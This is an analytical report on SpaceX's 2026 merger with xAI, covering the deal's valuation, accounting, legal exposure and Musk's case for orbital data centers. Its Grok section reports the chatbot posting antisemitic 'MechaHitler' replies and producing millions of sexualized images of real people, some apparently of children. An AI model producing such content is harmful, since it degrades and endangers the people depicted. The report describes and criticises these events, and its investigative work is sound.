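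SpaceX's valuation rose from $800 billion in December to $1 trillion, which favored its existing shareholders. If SpaceX had still been valued at $800 billion, xAI's owners would have received nearly 24 percent of the combined company instead of 20 percent.

Reuters reported that some of the banks hoping to manage SpaceX's listing had estimated it could go public at more than $1.5 trillion. At that figure, xAI's owners would have been due only about 14 percent of the combined company. Banks competing to manage a listing have a reason to estimate high, but the range shows how much the split depended on the price chosen for SpaceX. Each percentage point of the combined company was worth $12.5 billion.

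### Votes and cash

xAI, like SpaceX, had shares with different voting power. About 874 million of its shares, 27 percent of those in issue, belonged to high-vote classes, and these became SpaceX's ten-vote Class B shares. All the others became one-vote Class A shares. The exchange created about 125 million old-style Class B shares, on top of the 310 million SpaceX already had. Most must have gone to Musk, who held nearly all of the Class B shares afterwards.

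SpaceX canceled the xAI shares it already owned. It had bought these 54.9 million shares for $2 billion in mid-2025, and they were worth $4.1 billion at the merger price. Investors who had signed up for the January round but not yet paid could complete their purchases and receive SpaceX shares at the same ratio, as Tesla did.

Only current and former xAI workers could choose cash. The agreement calls them "service providers", a group that includes contractors, consultants and directors but not Musk or his trust. They had until 27 February to decide and could split their holdings between cash and shares. The offer was $75.46 for each share or stock unit they owned outright, and $75.46 less the exercise price for each option they could already exercise. Awards that still depended on further service became equivalent SpaceX awards.

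An engineer with 1,000 eligible xAI shares, for example, could choose between $75,460 in cash before tax and 144 SpaceX shares, with fractions rounded up under the agreement. The 144 shares became 720 in the May split and were worth $97,200 at the $135 listing price. In February neither the listing nor its price was certain, and private shares are hard to sell. Even so, a person who trusted the reports of a listing at $1.5 trillion had good reason to choose the shares.

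### No new goodwill

When one company buys another, US accounting rules normally require the buyer to record the target's assets and liabilities at their current value. If the buyer pays more than the net value of everything it can identify, it records the difference as an asset called goodwill. It must then test the goodwill regularly and record a loss if the business turns out to be worth less.

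SpaceX did not account for xAI as an ordinary purchase, because the same person controlled both companies before and after the deal. Accounting rules treat such a merger as a rearrangement of things the controller already had. According to SpaceX's prospectus, xAI's assets came into the combined books at their existing values, with no new goodwill or other intangible assets. SpaceX, xAI and X together had assets of $92 billion in the combined accounts at the end of 2025. Even if all of that had belonged to xAI, an ordinary purchase at $250 billion would have required SpaceX to add at least $158 billion in goodwill and higher asset values.

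SpaceX restated its past accounts as if the three companies had always been one, so its 2023 loss also includes a $3.8 billion write-down of intangible assets. The write-down probably came from Twitter, whose name Musk dropped in 2023 and whose business SpaceX did not acquire until 2026.

In February, securities lawyers told Reuters that SpaceX might be able to leave xAI's finances out of its listing documents if xAI was small enough relative to SpaceX. The common-control rules made that question irrelevant, and prospective investors received three years of combined results.

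The rules required this treatment, and it avoids presenting a price that one person controlled as if it were an independent valuation. But the accounts will not show whether $250 billion was too much. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* describes a complaint by SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds and owns no SpaceX stock. The group argued that staff departures around the merger should have led SpaceX to examine whether xAI's assets had lost value. SpaceX may still have to write down xAI's older assets, such as what remains from the Twitter purchase, but it cannot be required to write down the $250 billion because that amount never entered the books.

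### Was it the largest merger ever?

The financial data company LSEG counted the merger as the largest on record. By its figures, the previous record was the British mobile phone company Vodafone's $203 billion purchase of the German company Mannesmann in 2000. SpaceX's $250 billion price for xAI is 23 percent higher. The $1.25 trillion in many headlines is the value of the combined company and is not comparable with either price.

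The xAI deal was not a record after adjusting for inflation. US consumer prices rose by roughly 90 percent between early 2000 and early 2026, so Vodafone's purchase would have cost about $385 billion in 2026 dollars. The xAI deal was about a third smaller.

The two prices were also set differently. Vodafone, like SpaceX, paid in its own shares, but Vodafone and Mannesmann were both listed, so their shares had public market prices. Mannesmann's management opposed the bid, and Vodafone had to keep improving its offer until the shareholders accepted. xAI's shares were not listed, its management did not oppose the deal, and there was no rival bidder.

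The price had some basis, since investors in the January round had also paid $75.46 a share. But they bought less than a tenth of the company, and their shares were preferred, which usually gives holders a claim ahead of ordinary shareholders if a company fails or is sold cheaply. The merger valued ordinary shares, which lack that protection, at the same price, exchanging nearly every xAI share for 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. LSEG's figure of $250 billion is therefore accurate as the stated price, but a buyer independent of Musk might not have paid that much for the whole company.

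## Grok's safety record and the legal liabilities SpaceX took on

An independent buyer would also have worried about xAI's legal position. In the five weeks before the merger, users used Grok to produce an estimated three million sexualized images, many of real people and some apparently of children. Regulators and prosecutors on several continents opened investigations. Under the merger agreement, SpaceX could not recover any resulting losses from xAI's former owners.

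### The "MechaHitler" posts, July 2025

Grok has its own account on X, and users can tag it in a reply to get a public answer. On 8 July 2025 the account posted antisemitic remarks, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", the name of a video game villain.

xAI deleted the posts and apologized four days later. It explained that a software update, live for about 16 hours, had restored some old instructions to the model. They told Grok not to fear offending the politically correct and to match the tone of the post it was answering, so an extremist post invited an extremist reply. xAI removed the instructions and said the underlying language model was not at fault. That is plausible as an account of the trigger, but a model with firmer training against such content should have withstood a few careless sentences. xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions in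 May, when the chatbot kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

The episode had few consequences for xAI. A Turkish court ordered some of Grok's posts blocked, and Poland's government said it would complain to the European Commission. In the United States, the constitution protects most hateful speech. Within a week of the episode, the Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million.

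### The sexualized images

By May 2025, some users had discovered that Grok would edit photographs of women to remove their clothes. In late December this became a craze on X. A user would reply to a woman's photograph with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture publicly in the same thread. Some users asked for sexual poses, or for blood and bruises.

The most widely used count comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. From a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok generated, it estimated that users created and posted about 3 million sexualized images on X between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children. The equivalent rates in a later court complaint are 190 sexualized images a minute and one that appeared to show a child every 41 seconds (Silverman, 2026,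 *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*).

The figure for children is much less certain than the total. An estimate of 23,000 in 4.6 million corresponds to about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low, and mistakes in judging age could add to the error. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The study does not show that 23,000 is a minimum or that every image would meet the legal definition.

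Other counts, made with different methods, also showed abuse on a large scale. AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, examined 20,000 images from the last week of December and judged that 2 percent showed someone who looked 18 or younger. Bloomberg reported a count of 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour on 5 and 6 January. All of these counts covered images on X. Grok's separate website and app produced more explicit material. AI Forensics classed almost a tenth of 800 items recovered from them as photorealistic sexual activity involving people who looked very young.

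Musk said on 14 January that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok. That could have been true of the images sampled from X, which mostly showed people in underwear or revealing swimwear, but it would not have addressed the problem with them. His statement is hard to reconcile with what AI Forensics recovered from the app.

### Restrictions and later tests

From 9 January, Grok's account on X answered image requests only from paying subscribers, but anyone could still use the "Edit image" button on X or the standalone app. On 14 January X said it had stopped the account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Satter, Wang and Dastin report that xAI also said it blocked such images wherever they were illegal. Reporters could still produce them with the standalone app later that month. In March xAI limited Grok's image generator to subscribers everywhere,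 and in June Wired found that Grok was still hosting sexualized deepfakes of famous women.

By November the company was describing fuller protections. In a statement quoted by Silverman, it said that classifiers, programs trained to recognize prohibited content, screened every prompt before Grok made an image and every image afterwards. It blamed users who had deliberately broken its terms and worked around its safeguards, and said it reported them to the police. This may accurately describe the later system, but it doesn't fit early January, when a one-line public request was usually enough.

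Part of the explanation may be that xAI had few people working on the problem. Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, according to internal documents reported by the Washington Post and cited by Vergnolle. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

### Lawsuits in the United States

People whose pictures Grok had altered were the first to sue. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on 15 January after complaining of sexualized images, including one made from a childhood photograph. Two proposed class actions followed in federal court in California, on 23 January and 16 March, the second brought by three teenagers from Tennessee. According to SpaceX's prospectus, both include claims of negligence, invasion of privacy and strict liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective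 product even if it took care. The plaintiffs want compensation, punitive damages and the profits xAI made from the feature.

Such claims have no simple maximum. One federal law lets people who were victims of certain sexual offenses as children claim $150,000 each without proving a loss, but the prospectus does not specify which federal statutes the teenagers rely on. Vergnolle also mentions unproven accusations, reported in September 2026, that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material, which would be much worse than having weak filters.

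Liability will probably depend largely on who the law considers the creator of the images. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most liability for material that others provide. xAI can argue that users supplied the photographs and the requests. The plaintiffs can answer that xAI's model produced the images and Grok's own account published them. The plaintiffs seem to have the stronger argument, because xAI did more than host the images.

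State and local governments have mostly relied on consumer protection law, which lets them challenge the company's promises about safety. Baltimore sued on 24 March 2026, naming SpaceX alongside xAI and X. California's attorney general had opened an investigation in January, and 35 attorneys general had written to xAI demanding that it stop the images.

Oregon and Virginia sued on 23 November. According to Silverman, Oregon accuses SpaceX, xAI and X of misrepresenting Grok's safeguards, hiding known risks and acting unconscionably. The state alleges that they skipped industry-standard protections, such as outside evaluations and adequate testing before release, and promoted the "Spicy" mode of Grok's video generator to stand out from competitors. Oregon law allows a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each willful violation, so the total would depend on whether a court counted violations by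 advertisement, user or image. Virginia's consumer law allows up to $2,500.

Some of Oregon's evidence comes from the companies' own reports to the CyberTipline, the American clearinghouse for suspected child exploitation. Reports from xAI and X rose from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026, which may reflect more exploitation, closer monitoring, or both. More damagingly, fewer than 13,500 of the over 135,000 reports xAI had submitted since the start of 2025 were initially actionable. The rest lacked information that investigators needed.

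### The European Union

The European Commission opened an investigation into Grok's integration into X under the Digital Services Act on 26 January 2026, a week before the merger. The act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover. At the start of December, the Commission had not reached a decision.

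Vergnolle makes a good case that X broke the rule on assessment. X had published three annual risk reports without assessing Grok in any of them. In one, it called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread as low risk. X might argue that Grok is a separate product. That argument has some force for the standalone app, but it is much weaker for an account that posts on X and a button built into X. Vergnolle counts three variants of Grok and concludes that the reports should have covered it, either as part of X's service or as a related system.

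The Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025 over misleading blue checkmarks, a poor advertising archive and restrictions on researchers. It imposed the fine on X, X's Irish subsidiary, xAI and Musk personally, and all four appealed in February. In July the Commission accepted X's proposed remedies for breaches that led to the fine, Agence France-Presse reported in *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (Boursorama, 2026). The US government is pressing the Commission to enforce the DSA less strictly.

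A separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. It is part of the AI Act, which allows fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking an outright ban. The ban does not apply to what Grok did the previous winter, but any gap left in xAI's filters could now lead to a larger fine. Ireland's data protection regulator has been investigating X since February under the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, which allows fines of up to 4 percent of turnover. Irish police had 244 investigations into Grok images by March, about half of them involving child sexual abuse material.

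### Britain, France and other countries

On 12 January, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act into whether X protected people in Britain from illegal content. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Ofcom (2026) was still giving updates on the Grok investigation in mid-October. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Ofcom had separate concerns about illegal hate and terrorist content on X, although X had become faster at dealing with reports.

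Ofcom can also ask a court to block a service or cut off its British income. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, says Ofcom can start this process only while the service is breaking its duties. If xAI's filters now work in Britain, Ofcom has probably lost that option, although it can still fine X for January. Griffiths adds that fines are hard to collect from foreign services without British assets.

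Britain's privacy regulator opened investigations of X and xAI on 3 February, the day after the merger, which could lead to fines of up to £17.5 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover. In June the Labour MP Jess Asato sued xAI for misuse of private information over fake sexualized images of her.

The French case is criminal. Paris prosecutors were already investigating X for manipulating its algorithms and extracting data fraudulently. They widened the investigation to Holocaust denial after Grok wrote in November 2025 that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been for disinfection, and then to the sexual deepfakes. Police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February. Prosecutors summoned Musk for questioning on 20 April, but he ignored the summons, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The prosecutors said his absence would not stop them. Under French law, distributing sexual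 images of children online carries up to seven years in prison and a fine of €100,000, or €500,000 for a company. A conviction of Musk, its chief executive, would matter much more to SpaceX than the fine.

French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the deepfake controversy to inflate X's value, according to a March Le Monde report that Vergnolle links to. If they could prove it, that would call into question the $250 billion that SpaceX paid for xAI. This is only a suspicion, though, and the merger priced xAI's shares at what outside investors had accepted in its January funding round.

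Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January and restored access within about three weeks, after xAI made promises or changes. Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok's image tools had broken Canadian privacy law, but the commissioner cannot impose fines under that law. Brazil also opened an investigation.

### Gas turbines and older disputes

xAI built its data centers faster than the local grid could supply them, and made up the difference with gas turbines. For Colossus 2, its second data center in Memphis, it placed turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The federal Clean Air Act generally requires a permit before anyone builds a large new source of air pollution, and the permit sets limits and pollution controls. xAI has treated the turbines as temporary, mobile equipment, which Mississippi's regulators allowed to run without one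 for up to a year.

The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026 over turbines operating without permits. In July, Reuters counted 59 that lacked federal air permits. SpaceX's prospectus lists air permits for "permanent combustion equipment" among those the company needs, wording that fits xAI's position. But SpaceX also disclosed agreements, signed in early 2026, to buy another $925 million of turbines through 2029, so its reliance on turbines is long-term even if any single machine might be temporary.

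The maximum penalty under the Clean Air Act is about $124,000 a day for each violation. Over a year, this comes to $45 million if a court treats the site as one violation, or $2.7 billion if it counts 59 turbines separately. Judges usually award far less than the maximum, and the money would go to the government rather than the NAACP. An order to switch the turbines off would probably hurt xAI more, because it can't earn money from chips that have no power.

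SpaceX also took on older disputes involving X. In 2025 a Texas jury awarded the patent holder Vidstream $105 million over Twitter's video products, and the judge added $67 million in interest. Both sides have appealed. Music publishers are suing X for failing to remove songs that users posted without permission, though the court dismissed most of their claims.

The largest sum in the prospectus's list of cases is a Dutch foundation's demand for between €250 and €2,500 for each of 11 million people whose data Twitter's former advertising exchange allegedly misused. That would total €2.75 billion to €27.5 billion, and the top of the range exceeds SpaceX's 2025 revenue. In February 2026, however, an Amsterdam court declined to let the case proceed as a class action.

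### When a parent has to pay

A company keeps its liabilities when it is bought, so xAI's liabilities stayed with the LLC that SpaceX now owns, and X and the other subsidiaries kept their own. SpaceX normally stands to lose only what it has invested in these companies.

In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about pollution from a chemical plant in Michigan, the US Supreme Court ruled that a parent company is not liable merely because it owns a subsidiary and chooses its directors. The main exceptions are when the subsidiary's separate existence is a sham used for wrongful purposes and when the parent itself ran the polluting plant. The Court also said that a person who holds posts at both companies is presumed to be acting for the subsidiary when running its business. Musk's role at the top of SpaceX therefore does not by itself make SpaceX responsible for everything xAI does.

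Baltimore and Oregon, which sued SpaceX directly, also face a timing problem, because SpaceX did not own xAI when Grok's output of sexualized images peaked in early January. They will have to show that SpaceX itself did something wrong, most likely after 2 February, or persuade a court to disregard the legal separation between the companies. Nevada, where the LLC is registered, allows a court to do this only if treating the companies as separate would endorse a fraud or a manifest injustice. The evidence that Grok kept producing or hosting sexualized images into the summer helps the plaintiffs show wrongdoing by SpaceX itself, as does any decision by its managers about Grok's safeguards or the turbines.

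A parent company can also give up its protection from a subsidiary's debts by contract. xAI's subsidiaries have agreed to pay about $20.2 billion under three equipment leases with Valor, the investment firm of SpaceX director Antonio Gracias. According to the prospectus, either SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments. If SpaceX is the guarantor, Valor could collect from it directly.

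The liability shield between xAI and SpaceX is probably sound for ordinary claims, but SpaceX would have trouble using it. Letting xAI default on a judgment would put the data centers, the models and X at risk and alarm the group's lenders.

### Fines based on SpaceX's revenue

Fines based on turnover raise a different problem. Even if only X or xAI has to pay, the regulator must decide whose revenue to use when working out the maximum. The Commission's own wording of the DSA limit is "6% of the total worldwide annual turnover of the provider", in European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). For a decision in 2026, the relevant year would be 2025. SpaceX's AI segment had revenue of $3.201 billion that year, and SpaceX as a whole had $18.674 billion:

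6% × $3.201 billion = $192 million

6% × $18.674 billion = $1.12 billion

Using SpaceX's revenue thus makes the maximum almost six times higher. The same applies to the other laws.

| Law | Maximum share of turnover | Using the AI segment's 2025 revenue | Using SpaceX's 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | 6% | $192 million | $1.12 billion |
| AI Act, for banned practices | 7% | $224 million | $1.31 billion |
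| GDPR and its British counterpart | 4% | $128 million | $747 million |
| Online Safety Act | 10% | $320 million | $1.87 billion |

The choice of limit matters because the lower one, 6 percent of the AI segment's 2024 revenue, is $157 million. The December 2025 fine was €120 million, or about $140 million, so the lower limit would prevent the Commission from punishing the Grok images much more severely than the misleading checkmarks.

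Under the GDPR, it is fairly clear that the maximum fine would depend on the whole group's turnover. The EU's highest court has ruled that the maximum is based on the turnover of the whole "undertaking", a competition-law term for a group of companies that acts as one business. A parent that owns all of a subsidiary is presumed to control it and to belong to the same undertaking. Britain's Online Safety Act lets Ofcom make a parent jointly liable in some circumstances, and the maximum fine then depends on the whole group's revenue. Otherwise, only revenue from the regulated service counts, which would be less than the AI segment's total.

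The DSA is harder to interpret because it refers to the "provider". SpaceX can argue that X's Irish subsidiary provides the social network, and that its rocket and satellite internet businesses are unrelated. The Commission has already taken a broader view by including xAI and Musk in the 2025 fine. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that EU officials were considering counting SpaceX's revenue because Musk controlled both SpaceX and X. That is much easier to justify now that SpaceX owns X outright. In the appeal against the 2025 fine, the EU's General Court may rule on how broadly to define "provider".

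The merger date also complicates the calculation of the maximum fine. In *YKK v Commission* (2014), a competition case, the EU's highest court held that when a company broke the law before a new parent bought it, the maximum fine for that period depends on the company's own turnover. If the same reasoning applies under the DSA, the $192 million limit would apply to X's conduct up to 1 February 2026, and the $1.12 billion limit only to later conduct. The Commission could argue that Musk was already running the companies as a single undertaking before the merger. SpaceX's restated accounts would give that argument some support because they are based on Musk's common control, although the accounting test for control differs from the EU's.

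The Commission can probably use SpaceX's revenue to calculate the maximum fine for failures that continued after the merger. That would not make a billion-dollar fine likely, because the Commission must also consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

### What SpaceX disclosed and set aside

SpaceX warned investors in its prospectus that the investigations could cost it access to some markets, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access*. The loss would be serious if a ban extended beyond Grok to Starlink, which operates under licenses from national governments. Companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk, so the warning doesn't mean SpaceX expects to lose access. But it was unusually specific in naming Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes as possible sources of regulatory trouble.

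SpaceX had also set aside $530 million for litigation as of 31 December 2025. Accounting rules require a company to record such a sum when a loss is probable and can be reasonably estimated, so the total excludes any claim, however large, that fails either test. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* links part of the $530 million to complaints about Grok's images, but the note in the accounts does not make that connection. The Vidstream award and the EU fine, together about $310 million, could account for more than half of the total, and the lawsuits over the images began only in January. SpaceX said it could not estimate possible losses in its other cases.

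In August 2026, SpaceX's first quarterly filing as a listed company reported a smaller sum of $354 million for probable litigation losses (MLex, *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses*, 2026). *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) reported that the filing still described litigation over Grok's deepfakes, as well as patent, privacy and content moderation cases. The decrease could reflect claims that SpaceX had paid or settled, so it is not evidence that the remaining cases became less dangerous. The $354 million was less than a third of the highest fine the Commission could impose under the DSA if it used SpaceX's 2025 revenue, and SpaceX reported it more than three months before Oregon and Virginia sued.

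## Musk's memo of 2 February 2026: the case for AI data centers in orbit

The memo Musk posted on SpaceX's website on 2 February is about electricity, rockets and the Sun. It has fewer than a thousand words and gives no prices. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Musk did not mention Grok when he announced the merger. Peters (2026) reprinted the memo's opening in *Elon Musk merges SpaceX with xAI (and X)*, and SatNow's *SpaceX Officially Announced the Acquisition of Elon Musk's Startup xAI* contains nearly all of it.

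### From scarce electricity to cheap computing

Musk began by noting that AI depends on large data centers, which need immense amounts of power and cooling. He wrote that the world could not meet this demand on Earth, "even in the near term, without imposing hardship on communities and the environment".

He also argued that in the long term AI could keep growing only in space, because a millionth of the Sun's energy is over a million times what civilization now uses. That figure is low, since the Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and a millionth of that is nearly 20 million times humanity's current use of roughly 20 terawatts (20,000 gigawatts). But this argument has no bearing on the next few years, because the sunlight that reaches Earth is already several thousand times what people use.

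The third step is that a satellite in a suitable orbit has sunlight almost all the time and needs no fuel. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an earlier version of the prospectus, solar panels in orbit produce more than five times as much energy per unit area as panels on the ground. That is plausible, because sunlight in orbit carries about 1,360 watts per square meter around the clock. On the ground it reaches about 1,000 at best, and night, cloud and a low sun cut the average to about 250 or less.

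Musk acknowledged that no rocket in history could have carried the necessary mass of satellites into orbit. The world launched only about 3,000 tons in 2025. He argued that the need to launch thousands of Starlink satellites had forced SpaceX to fly Falcon 9 far more often, and that orbital data centers would force it to do the same with Starship. He envisaged hourly launches carrying 200 tons each.

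On this basis, Musk estimated that within two to three years "the lowest cost way to generate AI compute will be in space". Counting from the memo's date, that means between February 2028 and February 2029. Days earlier, SpaceX had made a vaguer version of the claim in its application for a satellite license, giving the timeframe as "within a few years", according to Scientific American.

Musk's forecast does not follow from his premises. Even if electricity is scarce on Earth, sunlight is constant in orbit and launch is cheap, computing in orbit could still cost more than on Earth, because the satellites also need chips that survive radiation and large surfaces to shed heat. Musk gave no prices that would allow the two to be compared.

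SpaceX was more careful in its prospectus, where investors can sue over misleading statements. It said that orbital data centers could "eventually" cost less than those on the ground, but gave no date, and that they might never be commercially viable. It expected to begin deploying them "as early as 2028". In November 2026, Musk moved the first launch up to the third quarter of 2027 and targeted massive scale by 2029, according to *Musk targets 3Q27 launch for Nvidia-powered space data centers* (Liang, 2026). Even on that schedule, SpaceX would have at most about 19 months between its first launch and the last date in the memo's forecast.

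The memo ends with a proposal for factories on the Moon that would build satellites and an electromagnetic launcher that would send them into deep space, adding 500 to 1,000 terawatts of computing a year. Musk has a financial interest in at least part of this plan. SpaceX has issued him 302 million restricted shares, worth about $41 billion at the June listing price, which vest only if the company reaches certain market values and completes data centers beyond Earth capable of 100 terawatts of compute a year.

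### Checking the arithmetic

Musk called the central calculation "the basic math":

1,000,000 tons a year × 100 kilowatts per ton = 100 gigawatts a year

The memo's multiplication is correct, since a million tons of satellites at 100 kilowatts per ton would supply 100 gigawatts. SpaceX had used the same numbers in its license application, which gave no date for reaching them, according to Satellite Today (2026). At the memo's 200 tons per flight, launching a million tons a year would take 5,000 flights, or about 14 a day. Hourly flights would lift 1.75 million tons a year, enough for 175 gigawatts.

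The memo's figures for payload per flight and power per ton are both better than anything SpaceX has shown since. SpaceX designed the current Starship, V3, to carry 100 tons, and only later versions are supposed to carry twice as much. *STARMIND*, SpaceX's web page for its orbital computing project, lists the company's first AI satellite, AI1, at 70 kilowatts per ton. With those two figures, launching 100 gigawatts would take almost three times as many flights as with the memo's.

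| | Metric tons a year | Flights a year | Average time between flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo: 100 kW per ton, 200 tons per flight | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Same satellites, 100 tons per flight | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 53 minutes |
| AI1 at 70 kW per ton, 100 tons per flight | 1,430,000 | 14,300 | 37 minutes |
| What SpaceX launched in 2025 | 2,213 | 170 | 2 days |

The memo's plan would therefore require 29 times as many launches as SpaceX made in 2025 and carry about 450 times the mass. The 170 launches presumably include five Starship test flights on top of the 165 by Falcon 9. SpaceX's tonnage grew by 30 percent in 2025. At that rate it would take 23 years to reach a million tons, or almost nine years if tonnage doubled every year. These figures give an idea of how far the company has to go, but they aren't forecasts, because Starship could increase tonnage suddenly.

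A few days after the memo, Musk said that 20 to 30 Starships could make 10,000 flights a year, and that SpaceX would build enough Starships for perhaps 20,000 to 30,000 flights a year (Fortune, 2026). To reach 10,000 flights with 20 to 30 rockets, each would have to fly about once a day. By the end of March 2026, the most reused Falcon 9 booster had been reused 34 times.

SpaceX would also have to expand its factories. Each AI1 satellite carries 150 kilowatts of computing at peak, so adding 100 gigawatts a year would take about 670,000 satellites a year. SpaceX's plant in Redmond, Washington, makes roughly 70 Starlink satellites a week, or 3,600 a year, according to Universe Today. At the memo's pace, SpaceX would need about 18 months to fill the million-satellite constellation it has asked to launch.

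For comparison, AI data centers in the United States drew about 4 gigawatts in 2024, according to a Deloitte study cited in The Space Review's *Musk's Moon mania*. Deloitte projected 123 gigawatts by 2035. A constant annual growth rate would put the 2026 figure at 7 or 8 gigawatts, which is probably too low, since xAI alone was running 1.4 gigawatts by August. The worldwide total is higher. Even so, one year of launches on the memo's scale would probably add more computing capacity than all the AI data centers on Earth now have.

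None of this refutes the forecast about cost, because space could become the cheapest place for AI with far fewer satellites than the memo describes. But a reusable rocket is cheap only if it flies often enough to spread the cost of building it and running its launch sites, so Musk's date for low prices depends on a flight rate that Starship has yet to approach.

### Why one company?

Musk called the merged company the most "vertically-integrated innovation engine on (and off) Earth" in the memo's first sentence. A vertically integrated company owns the successive stages of making and selling its product. The Space Review describes the aim as a company that could both deploy orbital data centers and use them. SpaceX already had the rockets, the satellite factories and the Starlink network, which would carry results back to the ground. xAI brought the models, a need for compute and experience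 running very large data centers.

Starlink is the precedent for Asplund's strategic case for the merger. SpaceX didn't have to wait for outside customers to order hundreds of Falcon 9 flights, because it had its own satellites to launch. Similarly, xAI would be the first customer for orbital data centers while outside companies held back. But Starlink itself sells to outside households, so the precedent doesn't show that SpaceX needed to buy xAI.

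Economists also use the hold-up problem to argue for common ownership, but that argument is weak here because Musk controlled both companies. The problem arises when one company spends heavily on equipment that only one customer can use, since the customer can later demand a lower price. A contract gives limited protection when nobody can specify the product in advance, and in February 2026 nobody could have specified an AI satellite in much detail. Even so, neither company was likely to take advantage of the other against Musk's wishes. The merger did spare him from setting a price every time SpaceX sold xAI a launch or a satellite. Each of those sales would have been a related-party transaction that other shareholders might have challenged.

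xAI could instead have signed a contract to rent computing in orbit from SpaceX. SpaceX has since shown in several ways that the parts of its plan can come from separate companies. In November 2025 it had already launched a test satellite carrying an AI server for Starcloud, a startup it does not own. It says that AI1 will accept computing modules from any provider. And in May 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic, a direct competitor of xAI, about 325,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis and Southaven. Anthropic is to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 after a reduced fee for the first two months. A full year of that is $15 billion, nearly five times the AI segment's entire revenue in 2025.

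The Anthropic deal also weakens the argument that SpaceX needed to own xAI to have a customer. Within four months of the merger, xAI was renting out perhaps half its computing power. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, attributes the AI segment's growth past Starlink in the third quarter partly to such leases and to reported deals with Anthropic and Google.

Still, the chips Anthropic rents were already in place, and either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice after the first three months. Nobody would finance thousands of satellites on the basis of such a contract. A long contract with xAI would have seemed safer, but its value would have depended on xAI's ability to pay, and xAI relied on raising new money from investors. *xAI Blasts Off* lists easier financing and the use of AI in SpaceX's own operations as possible benefits of the merger.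 The companies could have coordinated the rockets, satellites and models about as well through a contract, but a contract would not have let xAI draw on SpaceX's credit and share price.

### Was Earth running out of power?

In its prospectus, SpaceX supported the memo's opening premise with figures on American electricity. Generation grew by 0.1 percent a year from 2008 to 2023 and by less than 3 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, while demand from data centers rose much faster. The first figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because power companies generate what their customers use. Fifteen years of flat generation mostly show that Americans did not need more electricity, not that nobody could supply it. SpaceX adds that generation in China grew about twice as fast from 2023 to 2025. This suggests that the bottleneck is how quickly Americans build power plants and transmission lines, not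 a lack of room for them on Earth.

The delays are real, though. SpaceX says the industry benchmark for bringing a new 100-megawatt data center into service is two years. xAI was much faster with Colossus because it reused an old factory, but its orders for gas turbines through 2029 suggest that it does not expect the grid to meet its needs soon. Ordering that far ahead would also make sense if turbines were hard to get.

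Scarce power could make orbit attractive even at a higher price. SpaceX now describes satellites as "the fastest way to scale" because electricity is hard to find on Earth. A company that can sell computing two years sooner by using satellites may pay extra to do so. This argument differs from the memo's, and it holds only if Starship and the satellites are ready before new power plants are.

Meanwhile, the rated power of xAI's AI computing on the ground rose from 0.3 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 0.8 a year later and 1 gigawatt in March 2026. By August it was 1.4, according to Musk's presentation to staff, quoted in BASENOR's *SpaceX Pivots to AI* (2026). If every ton SpaceX launched in 2025 had been AI satellites with as much computing power per ton as the memo assumes, they would have added 0.22 gigawatts, less than half of what xAI added that year in and around Memphis.

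Musk's own plans are hard to reconcile with the idea that Earth could not meet demand in the near term. A month before the merger, Mississippi officials announced that xAI would spend $20 billion on another data center near Memphis, Fortune (2026) reported. In October 2026 Musk told investors that SpaceX could add about 10 gigawatts on land in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Could Add About 10 Gigawatts of Ground AI Capacity* (2026). To put the same amount in orbit, SpaceX would need about 1,430 Starship flights, each carrying 100 tons of AI1 satellites. The 10 gigawatts are a target, and an extreme one for a company that added 0.6 gigawatts in roughly the first eight months of 2026. But Musk probably would not have set it if he thought no more power was available on land.

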